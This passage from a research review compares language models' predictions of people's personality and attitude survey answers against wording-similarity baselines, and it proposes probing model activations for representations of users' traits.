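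As a wording baseline, Liu and colleagues predicted each person's answer to a new item from a weighted sum of that person's Big Five answers. They used a language model to score how similar the items' wording was, gave more weight to answers on similar items, and reversed the prediction where an item pointed the opposite way. This baseline reached 52 percent. By Garg's formula, with a ceiling of 1, the models closed at least (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 75 percent, of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

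The models were less accurate at predicting individuals' scores. Across five models, the average correlation between predicted and real scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.44, which means the predictions accounted for 14 to 20 percent of the variation. A model can capture the link between neuroticism and anxiety well and still predict a particular person's anxiety poorly.

The models also exaggerated the pattern. Correlations in Gemini's answers were about 1.42 times as strong as in the human data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of careless answers and other noise, and describe the models as idealised participants. The models' answers within each scale were indeed more consistent, with an average reliability of 0.87, against 0.75 for people.

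But some exaggeration follows from the task itself. Suppose ŷ is the best linear prediction of a person's anxiety y from their Big Five answers, and R is the correlation between ŷ and y. For any one of those answers, x,

corr(x, ŷ) = corr(x, y) / R.

If neuroticism correlates with anxiety at 0.5 and R is 0.7, predicted anxiety will correlate with neuroticism at 0.71. Real anxiety also depends on things the Big Five answers don't reveal, such as a sick parent, and the prediction leaves those out. The stronger correlations are therefore weak evidence that a model has a purified concept of anxiety, and a stereotype of anxious people would also strengthen them.

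Liu and colleagues also studied what the models wrote while reasoning. Before filling in the new questionnaire, the models tended to turn the 20 answers into a short character sketch, such as someone "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". When the researchers gave Claude only the sketch, the average correlation between its predictions and people's real scores fell from 0.44 to 0.40. Claude could therefore predict the scores almost as well from a short sketch as from 20 answers, which fits the idea that the model combines its evidence about a person before using it.

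However, the pooling happens in written text, and the sketch is made of trait words. The models may also have been trained on text about these questionnaires and the published correlations between them. An informative follow-up would change one word of the sketch, such as "pessimistic" to "optimistic", and check whether the answers about resilience and the future change while unrelated answers stay the same.

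### How much wording can predict alone

The baseline of 52 percent may also be too low. Hommel and Arslan show that an ordinary measure of similarity works badly on questionnaire items. In one widely used embedding model, "I am the life of the party" has a similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background", which means the opposite. "I often feel blue" is almost as close to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" as to "I feel that my life lacks direction", apparently because the first two both contain the word "often".

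Hommel and Arslan trained this model further in two steps. They first trained it on about 570,000 sentence pairs to give contradictory sentences negative scores. They then trained it on more than 74,000 correlations between items in real surveys. Afterward, they collected answers to 246 items from a new sample of Americans and compared the correlations in those answers with the model's predictions from the items' wording alone.

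| What the model predicted | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Correlations between whole scales | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A correlation of 0.84 means the model explained 71 percent of the variation in how strongly whole scales correlate. If a wording baseline also explained 71 percent on Liu and colleagues' questionnaires, their models would have recovered about 59 percent of the headroom instead of 75. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different scales and participants. The language models would probably still beat the wording baseline, but by less.

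It's also debatable whether the trained version measures only wording, since it learned a fact about people from survey data, namely which statements they tend to agree with together. Hommel and Arslan say it uses "nothing but semantic information contained in the items", but they count every pattern in how words occur in context as semantic. By that definition, if a language model learned that worriers sleep badly, that would also count as semantic information.

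Similar wording may even create some of the human correlations. *semanticfa* (2026) describes the semantic theory of survey response, a 2014 theory that the meanings of survey items largely determine how the answers relate. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) warns that people may answer similar items alike even if the items don't measure the same trait. Someone who has just agreed with "I worry a lot" would look inconsistent if they rejected "I often worry". A model could reproduce this correlation from the meanings of the two sentences, without any knowledge of people who worry.

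The same problem affects other research on survey texts. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) found that embeddings recover the dimensions of people's values about as well as human answers do. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) argues that such results can't replace human data, because a similarity score mixes what an item measures with how its author phrased it.

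### Attitudes with nothing in common on paper

Wording was least useful for attitudes. When Hommel and Arslan looked only at pairs of attitude items, the correlation between predicted and actual values fell to 0.34. A language model that predicts attitudes well is therefore more likely to be using something other than wording.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements about topics such as guns, the climate and work. Answers to "The government should prioritize addressing climate change" and "Increasing the number of guns is bad for society" correlated at 0.58, although the two sentences share almost no words. They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another, for every pair of statements.

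The correlations between statements implied by GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.77 with those in the human answers, and at 0.72 among pairs of statements with dissimilar wording. The similarity between two statements correlated at only 0.33 with how strongly the human answers to them were related. This is the clearest case here of a language model doing more than matching the wording of survey items.

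GPT-4o's correlations were often close to 1 or −1, which looks like a caricature of liberals and conservatives. This is partly due to the method, which calculated each correlation from only five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement. Predictions of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 would give a correlation of 0.87, even though they differ by only one point on a five-point scale.

Ma and Powell also had GPT-4o predict individuals' answers from several of their other answers. They trained a conventional statistical model on the human data to estimate the best achievable performance. The last column is calculated with Garg's formula, using chance as the floor and the statistical model's performance as the ceiling.

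| Answers given to the model | Chance | GPT-4o | Trained model | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with similar wording | 29.4% | 45.2% | 49.6% | 78% |
| Eight with dissimilar wording | 29.4% | 41.9% | 45.5% | 78% |

GPT-4o used the dissimilar statements about as efficiently as the similar ones, but it still relied on wording to some extent. For 24 of the 64 statements, the trained model did better with three dissimilar answers than with three similar ones, by 3.4 percentage points on average. On those 24, GPT-4o gained only 0.8 points from the dissimilar answers.

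GPT-4o could have produced these results by estimating a hidden variable, such as political outlook, from an answer about guns and using it to predict an answer about the climate. It could also have learned each link separately from text in which people who write about gun control also write about the climate. Researchers would have to look inside the model to distinguish these explanations, and Ma and Powell studied only its answers.

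### Who someone is, or what they have said before

A model could predict a person's opinions from the group they belong to or from what they have already said. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, using records from Debate.org, a site where users voted on questions from euthanasia to chess. Nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted whether 5,775 users would agree with later propositions, given each user's demographic profile, earlier stances, both or neither. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

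| Topic | Neither | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |

Overall, a person's earlier stances helped barely more than the profile did. Demographics mattered most for religion and politics, while earlier stances mattered most for sports and entertainment. Malone and colleagues suggest that tastes in sport depend more on personal experience than on group membership.

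However, the profiles listed each user's political and religious ideology along with age, income and education. Telling a model that someone is a libertarian and an agnostic is closer to stating their beliefs than to describing their background, so the scores for religion and politics provide little evidence of what the model could predict from age or income.

The study doesn't report a wording baseline either. The researchers removed earlier stances that were nearly identical to the proposition, but many closely related ones remained. In their example, the model is told that a user rejects "We are the main focus of God" and has to predict the user's view of "You need a God in order to explain the creation of the universe". A program that matched the word "God" might do well at this. The profile in the same example describes the user as agnostic, but the model's written reasoning refers to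 the user's "established atheism", a more extreme label than the one he gave himself.

The scores are low, but people may not do much better. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) used data from the same site and found that language models predicted users' stances from demographics and basic beliefs about as well as human participants did.

### The user's personality and the chatbot's own

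All these studies measure models' answers. To find out whether a model holds a variable for a user's extraversion, researchers would have to look for it in the activations, but most research on personality in activations concerns the model's own personality. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) searches for directions that match the Big Five in order to read and change the personality the model displays. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model a Big Five score using persona vectors, which are directions that strengthen or weaken a trait in the model's behaviour.

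Finding a direction that makes a chatbot chattier doesn't show that the chatbot can represent a chatty user. One way to test the difference is to have a shy user talk to a chatbot told to be bubbly. A probe for the chatbot's persona should then give a high reading for extraversion, and a probe for the user a low one. If a single direction responded to extraversion in both the chatbot and the user, the model might have a general concept of extraversion, or only a record of how lively the conversation was. The messages about a rich neighbour and a poor user provided a similar check for class.

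The closest work on users is *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, which covered the user's emotional state. Unlike a mood, which can pass within an hour, a trait should persist across conversations on different topics. The study also didn't test whether the model's inferences about users were correct.

A direct test could use conversations about ordinary tasks from people who had separately completed a personality questionnaire. The probe would have to improve the predictions of a classifier trained on the same people's words, and steering the model along the probe's direction should change its advice about holidays, jobs and weekends to suit an outgoing person. The test would also need many participants. If words alone reach a correlation of 0.37 with self-ratings, the probe might raise it by only a few hundredths, which a test on a hundred people couldn't reliably detect.
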